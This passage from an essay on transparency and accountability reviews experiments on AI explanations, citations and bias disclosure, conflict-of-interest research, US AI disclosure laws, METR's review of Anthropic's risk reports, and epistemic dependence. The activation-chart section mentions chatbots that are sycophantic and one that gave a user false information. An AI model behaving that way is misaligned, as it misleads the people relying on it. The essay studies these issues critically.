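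Correll and colleagues showed 83 people eight candidates each, along with a model's predictions, and asked them to judge who would pass. Everyone saw each candidate's profile and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The third group saw those statistics, charts comparing the candidate's scores with other people's, and short profiles of three similar candidates.

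All of this information was accurate, but none of it revealed the rule. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped to hide that the model failed every Black man. Weller worried about this kind of selection.

People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for people who saw the least. Following the model accounted for 89.3% of their mistakes in judging candidates, compared with 75.3% of other people's.

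The extra information also made people less likely to notice the discrimination. Of the 28 people who saw the least, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher proportion than in either of the other groups. This group rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9 out of 7, while people who saw more rated it at 4.8. Nobody in any group fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

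The charts and the profiles of similar candidates described only the candidates, so they would have looked the same next to a fair model's predictions. Any trust they added was therefore unwarranted. They may also have suggested innocent explanations for the model's predictions. A participant who saw that a candidate had poor grades could easily have assumed that the grades were why the model predicted failure.

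Each group had fewer than 30 people, and the groups' ratings of the model's gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. Correll and colleagues also chose the information to mislead, so their experiment is stronger evidence about the effects of carefully selected facts than about developers who are trying to be informative.

### Explaining a lender's decisions

The largest of these experiments tested explanations that were not designed to mislead. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, reports an experiment in which 8,860 British adults were asked to imagine applying for credit. Each saw five applications that an algorithm had helped to decide, and chose whether to accept or challenge each decision. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes,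 and they earned money for correct answers.

Two of the decisions were correct, one an acceptance and the other a rejection. The other three were wrongful rejections, each with a different cause:

- The algorithm had the wrong data. Its records showed that a debt collector had pursued the applicant, but the applicant's profile showed that this had not happened.
- The algorithm relied too heavily on one fact. It rejected someone over a debt collection account, although the applicant earned £180,000 a year and was using only 11% of their available credit.
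- The algorithm ignored a relevant fact, which was that the applicant earned £280,000 a year.

Belton and colleagues randomly gave each person one of four explanations. The data explanation listed all the information available to the algorithm, where it came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants. The features explanation listed only the information the algorithm had considered, how important each item was, and whether it helped or hurt the application. A combined explanation included parts of both, and a fourth added the exact rule the algorithm had applied.

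The table shows results for people who saw the data explanation, and the difference in percentage points for everyone else.

| | Data | Features | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct judgements, all five decisions** | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| **Caught the wrong data** | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| **Caught the reliance on one fact** | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| **Caught the ignored fact** | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
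| **Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision** | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked were worse at judging its decisions, but felt more able to challenge them. They were also 12 to 16 percentage points more likely to say they had enough information.

Participants had learned something from the explanations. About 67% of those who saw the data explanation could identify the factor that mattered most in the algorithm, compared with around 84% of the others. But people can identify that factor without knowing whether it should matter most.

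Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the algorithm's reasoning checked whether it had followed that reasoning, not whether the reasoning was any good. In support of this, 71% of people who saw the combined explanation caught the reliance on one fact, but only 59% did so when the explanation also included the exact rule. The proofs of procedural regularity that Kroll and colleagues recommend might likewise distract people from asking whether a rule is any good.

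Suppose people review 100 correct rejections and 100 wrong ones that rely too heavily on one fact. At the rates in the experiment, people who saw the data explanation would accept about 94 of the correct rejections and 23 of the wrong ones, so about 80% of the rejections they accepted would be correct. People who saw the rule would accept about 93 of the correct rejections and 41 of the wrong ones, so about 69% of those they accepted would be correct.

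The experiment is limited evidence about disclosure. Everyone received an explanation, so it cannot show whether any of the explanations was better than none. The data explanation included facts that the algorithm had not considered, which may have made it easier to notice that one was missing. The three rejections also may not all have been wrong. Belton and colleagues classified them using a simplified model of who would miss a payment, and a cautious lender might reasonably turn down someone with a recent debt collection account, whatever their income.

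The experiment measured people's confidence in their own judgement, not their trust in the lender. Someone who feels able to spot mistakes may be more suspicious of a lender, or may trust it more because they expect to notice anything serious. The rise in confidence was only 4 to 6 percentage points, and it matters mainly because people's judgement got worse.

### Citations that few people check

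Many AI chatbots link to sources. A citation is a small disclosure that is unusually easy to check, because a reader can follow the link and see whether the source supports the answer.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, while others saw one or five with each answer. Some of those who saw citations got random ones, which linked to pages the researchers' website had found for other participants' questions.

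Answers with no citations scored 7.73 on average, answers with one scored 8.10 and answers with five scored 8.17. The difference between one citation and five was not statistically significant.

Ding and colleagues report that citations increased trust even when they were random, but their figures support this only weakly. After adjusting for characteristics such as age and education, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, and random ones scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones. Random citations therefore scored only about 0.13 points higher than no citations, and the researchers did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. They also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten of them, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

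Participants could check a citation by moving the mouse over it to reveal its web address, but they did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. The answers they checked tended to receive lower trust ratings. But participants chose which answers to check, so the experiment does not show that checking lowered their trust. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer. Ding and colleagues favour this interpretation, drawing on Baier's idea that people who trust someone feel less need to monitor them.

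Random citations lost their advantage when people checked them. Those answers scored 7.55, which was not significantly different from answers with no citations. However, people who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's next few answers any less. They seem to have treated it as a problem with one answer rather than evidence about the chatbot.

Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 American adults, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*. They found that links raised trust in AI search results whether or not the links were valid, while an explanation of how the system worked had no effect on average. This is better evidence than Ding and colleagues' that worthless links can reassure people. The two experiments had different results on whether people trust valid links more, but neither showed that worthless links reduced trust compared with no links. A developer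 who added links without checking them would therefore have risked little loss of trust.

### A view inside a chatbot

People usually create their own chatbots by writing instructions, such as "be supportive", and may not foresee the results. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tried to help by showing people what was happening inside the model.

They examined a small open language model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text. To find a pattern for empathy, they instructed the model to be empathetic in some cases and cold in others, and calculated the difference between its average activations in the two. They could then measure how far a user's instructions moved the activations in the empathetic direction. They did the same for seven other traits, including toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want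 to hear. A circular chart showed the results, with a longer wedge for a stronger trait.

Karny and colleagues asked 80 people to create a chatbot for emotional support and gave them ten minutes to talk to it. The chart was shown to 42 of them. Before it appeared, everyone predicted how strongly their instructions would bring out each trait. They misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected their chatbots to be more honest and less sycophantic than the activations indicated, so they had something to learn from the chart.

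Afterwards, people who had seen the chart gave their chatbot an average trust rating of 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for the others. But they did not feel better able to predict its unintended behaviour. They also did not revise their instructions more often, and their finished chatbots had similar traits to everyone else's. They still rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, and most wanted to use it again. Karny and colleagues suggest that the chart may have increased trust by making people more comfortable.

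It is unclear whether the chart made people's actual predictions more accurate, because Karny and colleagues asked for predictions only before showing it. One participant did learn from the chart. They had told their chatbot to be truthful, saw from the chart that honesty was not a priority, and then received false information from the chatbot. A useful chart should reduce trust in a chatbot like that one and increase it in an honest one, but the average rise in trust does not show whether this happened.

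The rise may not be real. People in the chart group already trusted their chatbots slightly more before they saw the chart, and trust did not increase significantly more in their group than in the other. Of the ten comparisons Karny and colleagues made between the groups, only trust after the conversation differed significantly (p = 0.042). If the chart had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 40%.

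### When better understanding lowered trust

If people can see what is wrong with a system, a disclosure can make them trust it less. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 818 people the recommendations of a biased loan-approval model. When the researchers tested the model on a sample of applicants, it gave loans to 24% of the men and 1.4% of the women.

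Each participant saw seven cases, each with a chart showing how the applicant's age, education, occupation, working hours and sex had affected the recommendation. One case compared a man and a woman who were otherwise identical but received different recommendations. The researchers asked factual questions about the model to measure how well participants understood it. They also asked whether it was biased and how much participants trusted it.

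In the first part of the research, 438 people each used one of six existing kinds of chart. Those who understood the model better tended to trust it less (a modest correlation of −0.28), seemingly because they noticed more bias. Once Kaufman and colleagues took perceived bias into account, understanding had no clear effect on trust. People were also poor judges of their own understanding, with a correlation of only 0.33 between how well they thought they understood the model and how well they actually understood it.

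These correlations do not show what caused what, so Kaufman and colleagues ran three experiments, each changing one thing between two groups. The table gives each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| What changed | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chart of the biased model gave exact figures | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
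| A fairer model replaced the biased one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| A more cluttered chart showed the same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The comparison between the fair and biased models is close to the test that Jacovi and Miller proposed. The researchers made the system more trustworthy while keeping the form of the disclosure the same, and people trusted it more. Trust therefore depended partly on the system's quality. The fair model was slightly less accurate than the biased one (79.0% compared with 81.4%), so people probably trusted it more because it was fairer.

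The cluttered chart added relevant information, in graphs of how the recommendation would change if the applicant's details were different. People understood the model almost as well as before, but they noticed less bias and trusted it more. Cluttering the chart raised trust nearly half as much as making the model fairer did, and would probably cost a lender much less.

People also trusted the model more if they thought it would give them a loan. Some were suspicious as soon as they saw that the model considered sex or age, even with the fair model. Discrimination against women is a well-known problem with AI, and Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that people may have been looking for it. They might not have noticed a less familiar fault in the same charts.

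### Access, explanations and invented reasons

A public body can let people inspect its algorithm, explain the algorithm's decisions, or do both. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared access with explanation in two hypothetical cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanation affected trust more than access did, and to some extent it also increased trust in the official who made the decision. The results were inconsistent across the two cases.

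This counts somewhat against the idea that people are reassured just by having a technical report they could read. But Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the study in *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No* and found that access mattered too, while confirming that explanations increased trust. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues (2025) also reported that explanations raised citizens' trust in an algorithm that makes recommendations for the police.

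None of this shows that the additional trust was warranted. A visa office could invent a plausible reason for refusing an application, and an applicant who could not check it might find it as reassuring as the real one.

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested invented reasons directly. They asked 80 people to guess whether each of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last. Participants then saw a supposed AI's predictions and could change their answers. The predictions were right only half the time, and the researchers made the AI disagree with about half of each person's answers.

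Half the participants also saw an explanation for each prediction. Spillner and colleagues produced these by picking a line of the lyrics at random and telling ChatGPT to explain the prediction as if that line had influenced it most. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, although participants had been told that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics. Nobody pointed out this discrepancy, and most of those who commented found the explanations at least somewhat plausible.

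The invented explanations did not make people more willing to follow the AI. Seven of the 40 people who saw them changed at least one answer to match the AI's, compared with ten of the 40 who saw only its predictions. This difference could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the explanations put people off. People who saw the explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI (median −0.22, compared with −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2), but only 31 people completed that questionnaire.

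Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people lost trust in others who admitted to using AI in their work. Such an admission tells people something about the person who used the AI, such as how much of the work they did themselves. This differs from disclosing how an AI works, so the finding does not by itself show that this second kind of disclosure reduces trust.

### Small samples, self-reported trust and low stakes

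Several of these experiments were too small to give precise answers. Spillner and colleagues' study, with 40 people in each of two groups, had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 0.63 standard deviations or larger. All the effects on trust in Kaufman and colleagues' three experiments were smaller than that. Small studies can therefore miss real effects, and when they do find one, they tend to overestimate its size.

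Most of the researchers measured trust by asking people about it. They usually asked how accurate or dependable a system seemed, so the answers measure something closer to confidence than to trust in Baier's or Hawley's sense. People's answers may also differ from what they do. In Correll and colleagues' experiment, people who reported more trust in the model also followed it more often, but in Spillner and colleagues', people who saw explanations reported more trust and were, if anything, less likely to follow the AI.

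The stakes were also low. No participant lost a loan or a legal career by trusting the wrong model, and those in the lending experiment could lose only part of their payment. People might read more carefully if they had more to lose, though the example of a bank's new terms suggests that they might not.

Correll, Belton, Ding, Karny, Kaufman and their respective colleagues all recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their results are about members of the public who spend a few minutes with a system and may not apply to regulators or professional auditors.

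### Why the results differ

The table summarises what the experiments found about trust and judgement. It leaves out studies that measured only trust.

| Study | Did trust or confidence rise? | Did judgement improve? | Did trust follow the system's quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correll and colleagues | Yes | No, people noticed less discrimination | Unknown, but the added charts would have looked the same for a fair model |
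| Belton and colleagues | Confidence rose a little | It got worse overall, but improved slightly for wrong data | Unknown |
| Karny and colleagues | Possibly | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kaufman and colleagues | It fell when a clearer chart exposed bias | Yes, with the clearer chart | Yes, but clutter also raised it |
| Spillner and colleagues | Possibly | No clear change | Unknown |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers disclosed. Correll's and Kaufman's models both discriminated, but Kaufman's charts showed how much an applicant's sex had affected the predictions, while Correll's showed everything except the importance of race and gender. More information helped people if it included the fault, but misled them if it only gave other facts that could explain the same predictions.

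People also catch some kinds of fault more easily than others. In the lending experiment, more than nine in ten people caught the wrong data, whichever explanation they saw, because they could compare the algorithm's record with the applicant's profile. To catch the ignored income, they had to notice what the algorithm had left out and decide for themselves that it mattered. Only about half did so, even with the most helpful explanation. A developer could help readers by putting the relevant facts side by side, but only for faults it knows about and is willing to reveal.

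People also have to check what is disclosed. Ding's participants could have discovered that a citation was random by moving the mouse, but they rarely did. Belton's participants were there to look for mistakes and earned money for finding them, so they probably did better than a lender's ordinary customers would.

Finally, people differed in what they believed beforehand. Kaufman's participants already knew that a lender should not favour men, so they recognised the problem when a chart showed it doing so. People with less prior knowledge may be easier to reassure. Li and Aral's explanation of AI search made no difference to trust on average, but it increased trust among people who had never used generative AI.

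Spillner's participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer only about 8% of the time, with or without an explanation. Making people decide first may therefore protect them from a persuasive but worthless explanation. It may also stop them from taking good advice, since they changed their answer only about 11% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong.

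## Openness in place of accountability

In most of these experiments, people who noticed a fault could mark a decision as wrong or trust the system less, but they could take no action against its builders. Accountability is the usual remedy because it lets someone demand an explanation and act if the explanation is bad.

### What accountability adds to disclosure

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a manager. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but the definition works equally well for companies.

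Suppose a water company puts its lead readings on its website and does nothing else.

| Part of accountability | Does publishing the readings supply it? |
|---|---|
| A forum | No, the company is addressing anyone who happens to look |
| An obligation | Only if a law or contract requires the company to publish |
| An explanation of conduct | Partly, since the readings describe the water but not why the company left lead pipes in place |
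| Questions | No, readers cannot make the company answer |
| Judgement | Readers may form opinions, but nobody has the job of reaching a verdict |
| Consequences | Only if customers can leave, or someone with power over the company reads the figures |

A regulator investigating the company would still want the readings, and Bovens regards open government as an important prerequisite for accountability. Open government alone falls short of accountability because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum.

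Bovens argues that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, because this separates being answerable from merely handing over information. Other scholars think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens interprets consequences broadly, from a minister having to resign to bad publicity, which alone can ruin a career. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. Many audit offices can only expose waste, and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister responsible.

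If bad publicity counts, a disclosure that journalists read critically may already provide weak accountability. Jonathan Fox's *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (2007) explains that this often fails because transparency works through shame, and some organisations are shameless. Fox also distinguishes clear transparency, which reveals how an institution actually behaves, from opaque transparency, which does not. Under soft accountability, an institution has to answer for its conduct; under hard accountability, it can also face sanctions. A water company that publishes citywide averages is opaquely transparent. If it published readings for each street, residents could see what it had done and might get it to answer them at a public meeting, but they still could not fine it.

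### Offering openness when people ask for accountability

Organisations may often offer openness when people want accountability, and openness may sometimes achieve the same results. Evidence for one claim is not evidence against the other. A company might publish a report to keep regulators away, and then behave better as a result.

In *"Transparency-Washing" in the Digital Age*, the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute (2021) argues that technology companies' talk of transparency draws attention away from their substantive obligations and towards minor points of procedure that have little chance of changing anything. For example, a company might publish detailed error rates for its facial recognition software, and people could then argue about the rates for years without discussing whether the police should use the software at all. Zalnieriute calls this preoccupation with procedure "procedural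 fetishism", and in *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State* extends the charge to governments and scholars.

In *The pseudo-panopticon*, Coombs and Holladay (2013) examine a similar practice in corporate social responsibility, where companies use claims of transparency to "cultivate the impression of full disclosure". The panopticon was Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. A company can usually count the visitors to its responsibility page, so it may know that nobody is looking, even though many people believe the internet puts companies in the inmates' position.

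Such charges are hard to test, because a company that wants to avoid regulation and one that wants to inform people might publish the same report. Attention to detail can also lead people towards the substance of a problem, as it did when James Chanos read Enron's filings.

The problem can arise even when nobody is evasive. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale discuss whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which such a right gives people the illusion of a remedy because most lack the time, money and expertise to use it. An individual explanation may also hide what was done to a group. A woman refused a loan by the biased model that Kaufman and colleagues tested could learn how her own details affected the decision, but not how rarely the model lent to women.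 Edwards and Veale put more hope in measures that do not rely on each person's vigilance, such as assessing a system's effects before anyone uses it.

Having a forum does not guarantee accountability either. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power describes how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors cannot watch every operation or lesson, so they check whether the organisation has a system for monitoring itself. The organisation then puts its effort into producing records that an auditor can check. Power calls these audits "rituals of verification", which reassure outsiders without telling them much about the work. After a scandal, people tend to demand more auditing instead of asking whether auditing can do what they expect of it. Power interprets this trend more than he measures it, and an audit that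 is partly a ritual can still uncover theft.

In *Trust, Trustworthiness and Audit* (2009), O'Neill shares some of these worries but wants to reform accountability, not abandon it. She says that accountability should give people incentives to act in trustworthy ways and give non-experts evidence for deciding whom to trust. Many systems do neither. Schools held accountable for exam results may teach children to pass exams at the expense of educating them. League tables are easy for parents to read, but counting good passes treats a pass as worth the same in every subject.

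O'Neill's alternative is "intelligent accountability". She argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures that much of what professionals do cannot be reduced to standard indicators, so they should account for it to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it. In 2009 she added that an institution cannot serve both purposes by giving professionals audit and everyone else public relations.

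### What advisers do after disclosing a conflict of interest

Disclosing a conflict of interest is a common example of openness replacing accountability. A bank could stop paying its advisers commission on the funds they recommend, but it is cheaper to keep the commission and tell the client about it.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested the effect of such warnings in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Clients saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance and earned more for guessing its value accurately. Advisers could study the jar up close, and each sent a client a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the client guessed accurately. Others earned more when the client guessed high, and only some of their clients knew this. The table gives average values to the nearest dollar.

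| | Adviser gains from accurate guesses | Adviser secretly gains from high guesses | Adviser openly gains from high guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adviser's suggestion** | $16 | $20 | $24 |
| **Client's guess** | $14 | $17 | $18 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more when their clients knew about the conflict. These clients discounted the advice more, guessing about $6 below the suggestion, compared with about $3 for clients who did not know. But their advisers had raised the suggestions by another $4, so the clients' guesses still ended up slightly higher. Clients who knew about the conflict made the least accurate guesses and earned the least, and their advisers earned the most.

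Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may raise their suggestions because they expect clients to discount them. They may also feel that clients who have had fair warning can look after themselves. The researchers' 2011 follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, supported both explanations. Clients again discounted too little, though seeing biased advice next to unbiased advice helped them.

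A warning can also put pressure on the person who receives it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it, because refusing felt like accusing the adviser of bias. The pressure eased when they could decide in private, or when the warning came from someone other than the adviser. They were relying on advice they did not trust, like Tallant's character who had to depend on incompetent caterers.

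Disclosure usually carries no consequences for advisers. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) ran an experiment in which clients could pay to punish their advisers, and found that disclosure combined with this power made advice less biased.

Guessing the value of coins for a stranger is very different from advising a patient over many years, and evidence from medicine is thin. *Disclosing conflicts of interest in patient decision aids* reports a systematic search for evidence that such disclosure reduces biased decisions. The search found no direct evidence, but the committee that ran it still recommended keeping disclosure as a mark of quality and noted a broad consensus that it is desirable.

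Disclosure also does not necessarily discourage people from having conflicts of interest. *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012), an editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, reports that nearly 70% of the task force revising the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders had financial ties to drug companies. The figure had been 57% for the previous edition, and it rose despite a new policy on conflicts of interest. The editors worried that disclosure might make bias worse, but these percentages measure only how common the ties were.

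### When publishing disciplines the publisher

The best defence of disclosure is that it can change the conduct of whoever has to make it, even if it does little for readers. In *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything* (2014), Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman review evidence that people often ignore or misunderstand disclosures, but they also find this effect on the disclosers. They call it the "telltale heart effect", after Edgar Allan Poe's story of a murderer who confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart beating. A company that overestimates how closely people will read its label may improve the product before printing it. For example, many manufacturers changed their recipes when American food labels had to state the amount of trans fat.

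Advisers can also respond this way. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. Advisers in the coin experiment had no such choice. Disclosure may therefore work better on conflicts people can give up than on those built into a job.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied eighteen targeted disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007). Such policies require organisations to publish standardised facts for a particular purpose. Many achieved little. The successful ones put information where people were already making a decision, and the organisations noticed when those decisions changed.

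Their examples include the hygiene grades that Los Angeles County restaurants have had to display since the late 1990s, which diners can see in the window while choosing where to eat. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hygiene scores had risen and hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by about 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness. A salmonella outbreak had raised admissions in southern California before grading began, so admissions would have fallen anyway.

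The Toxics Release Inventory is another often-cited example. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, and reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade. But the factories estimate their own releases. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) checked the reports against air monitor readings and found that the readings for lead and nitric acid did not show the large reductions that factories had reported, so some factories may have cut their reported releases more than their actual ones.

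Disclosure can discipline an organisation even when few people read it, most likely when the organisation has to publish a figure that is comparable with others and hard to fake. In Los Angeles, public inspectors grade restaurants on hygiene and can close a filthy one. The restaurants therefore answer to the inspectors as a forum, as well as disclosing their grades to diners.

### What AI developers have to publish

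American states are requiring AI developers to disclose more. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

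These laws do create some accountability. In California, the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a framework, breaks the one it has published, or makes materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But each developer writes its own framework, so a company that promises very little may face no penalty for conduct that would break a stricter one. Kroll's tax office, with its sealed audit rule, had the same weakness.

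The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company that New York's law covers. Unless bad publicity or a lawsuit would cost far more, a fine that size would deter a dishonest developer only if detection were nearly certain.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor can ask questions that a reader of a published framework cannot, and can reach a verdict. But audits can fail, as Enron's did, and how much these add will depend on what the auditors examine and who chooses and pays them. If they check only that a developer has followed its own procedures, they may produce the comfort that Power describes.

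Without such laws, companies decide how much to disclose, and many disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models, including how they built the models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. According to Stanford University (2025), the best companies scored around 75, a middle group around 35 and the worst around 15, with IBM scoring highest.

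The fall in the average score overstates how much less companies disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers had raised the standard for several indicators, and that four of the thirteen companies were new to the index. A company could therefore lose points while still disclosing everything it had before. Still, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* concludes that individual companies have become much less transparent, citing Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31.

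The index is a fair test of whether public shaming makes AI developers more open. It ranks named companies every year, but Stanford HAI found that their openness depended mainly on how much each company chose to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. A low score evidently does not worry all of them. California's law came into force after this edition, so the next one may show whether a legal duty works better. However, the index measures disclosure, not safety, so a company could score highly by fully documenting a dangerous model.

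### An evaluator inside Anthropic

Some developers have also let outsiders question them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports that assess the dangers of its own AI. One danger is that AI will speed up AI research so much that nobody can manage the results. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, has reviewed the reports' assessment of this danger.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, and judged the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR found that the sample was too small and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. An ordinary reader could have objected to the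 small sample, but would have struggled to discover that a missing answer had been counted as a "no".

In August, Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a sentence from that version that the public did not see: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

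The public statement was accurate on that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it understated the acceleration by letting readers imagine a much lower figure, and it left out Anthropic's doubts. The difference mattered because Anthropic uses a doubling in the pace of progress as a warning sign. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

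METR based its estimate of Anthropic's progress on much better access than the public has. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

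METR could question Anthropic and publish a judgement, but Anthropic controlled much of the process. It could refuse requests for information. Midway through the process, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. It could also remove non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, and METR could at least tell readers that the redactions existed. Under earlier terms, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of another part of the August report, although Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*,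 state that Anthropic made no redactions.

METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. As the forum, METR therefore faced possible consequences for its own judgement, whereas in Bovens's definition it is the actor who may face consequences from the forum's judgement.

Anthropic's openness was still worth having. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of the company's risk reports but changed his mind because the August one revealed alarming things Anthropic did not have to disclose. The November assessment also let outsiders compare the company's conduct with its own policy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, did so the next day in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic"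 acceleration, which requires that progress be twice as fast as before and that AI be a plausible cause.

That week Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold, and on 10 November it stated in an amended securities filing that it had met it. Anthropic based this statement on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's findings may have contributed, but the timing does not show that they did. METR had no power to require the statement or any action in response to it.

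Congress might be able to impose consequences. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress could demand the redacted evidence, question the company's executives under oath and change the law if it disliked their answers. METR could then do for Congress what an audit office does for a parliament. But if a forum cannot bring about consequences, directly or through someone else, the account it receives is only information, however frank.

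## Relying on experts to read for the public

METR studied evidence at Anthropic that the public never saw, and most people who heard its findings had to take them on trust. People often rely on others in this way. Airline passengers, for example, leave maintenance records to inspectors. If a few competent and independent people can assess a disclosure, perhaps everyone else can rely on their verdict, even if most readers can't understand the disclosure itself. This arrangement can be called delegated assessment.

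### Why it can be rational not to check

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car needs its carburettor rebuilt. He could look into any one of them, but he doesn't have time to look into them all. He argues that people can have good reason to believe something if they have good reason to think someone else has the evidence for it.

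He goes further and argues that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. A patient who reads up on a disease and overrules the doctor will usually end up with a worse belief than one who defers. The patient can raise objections, but has to let the doctor judge whether they are any good.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Collecting the data alone took about fifty physicists some fifty person-years. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

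Hardwig allows laypeople to refuse to defer to an expert if they have reason to think the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, because other experts can test the argument itself.

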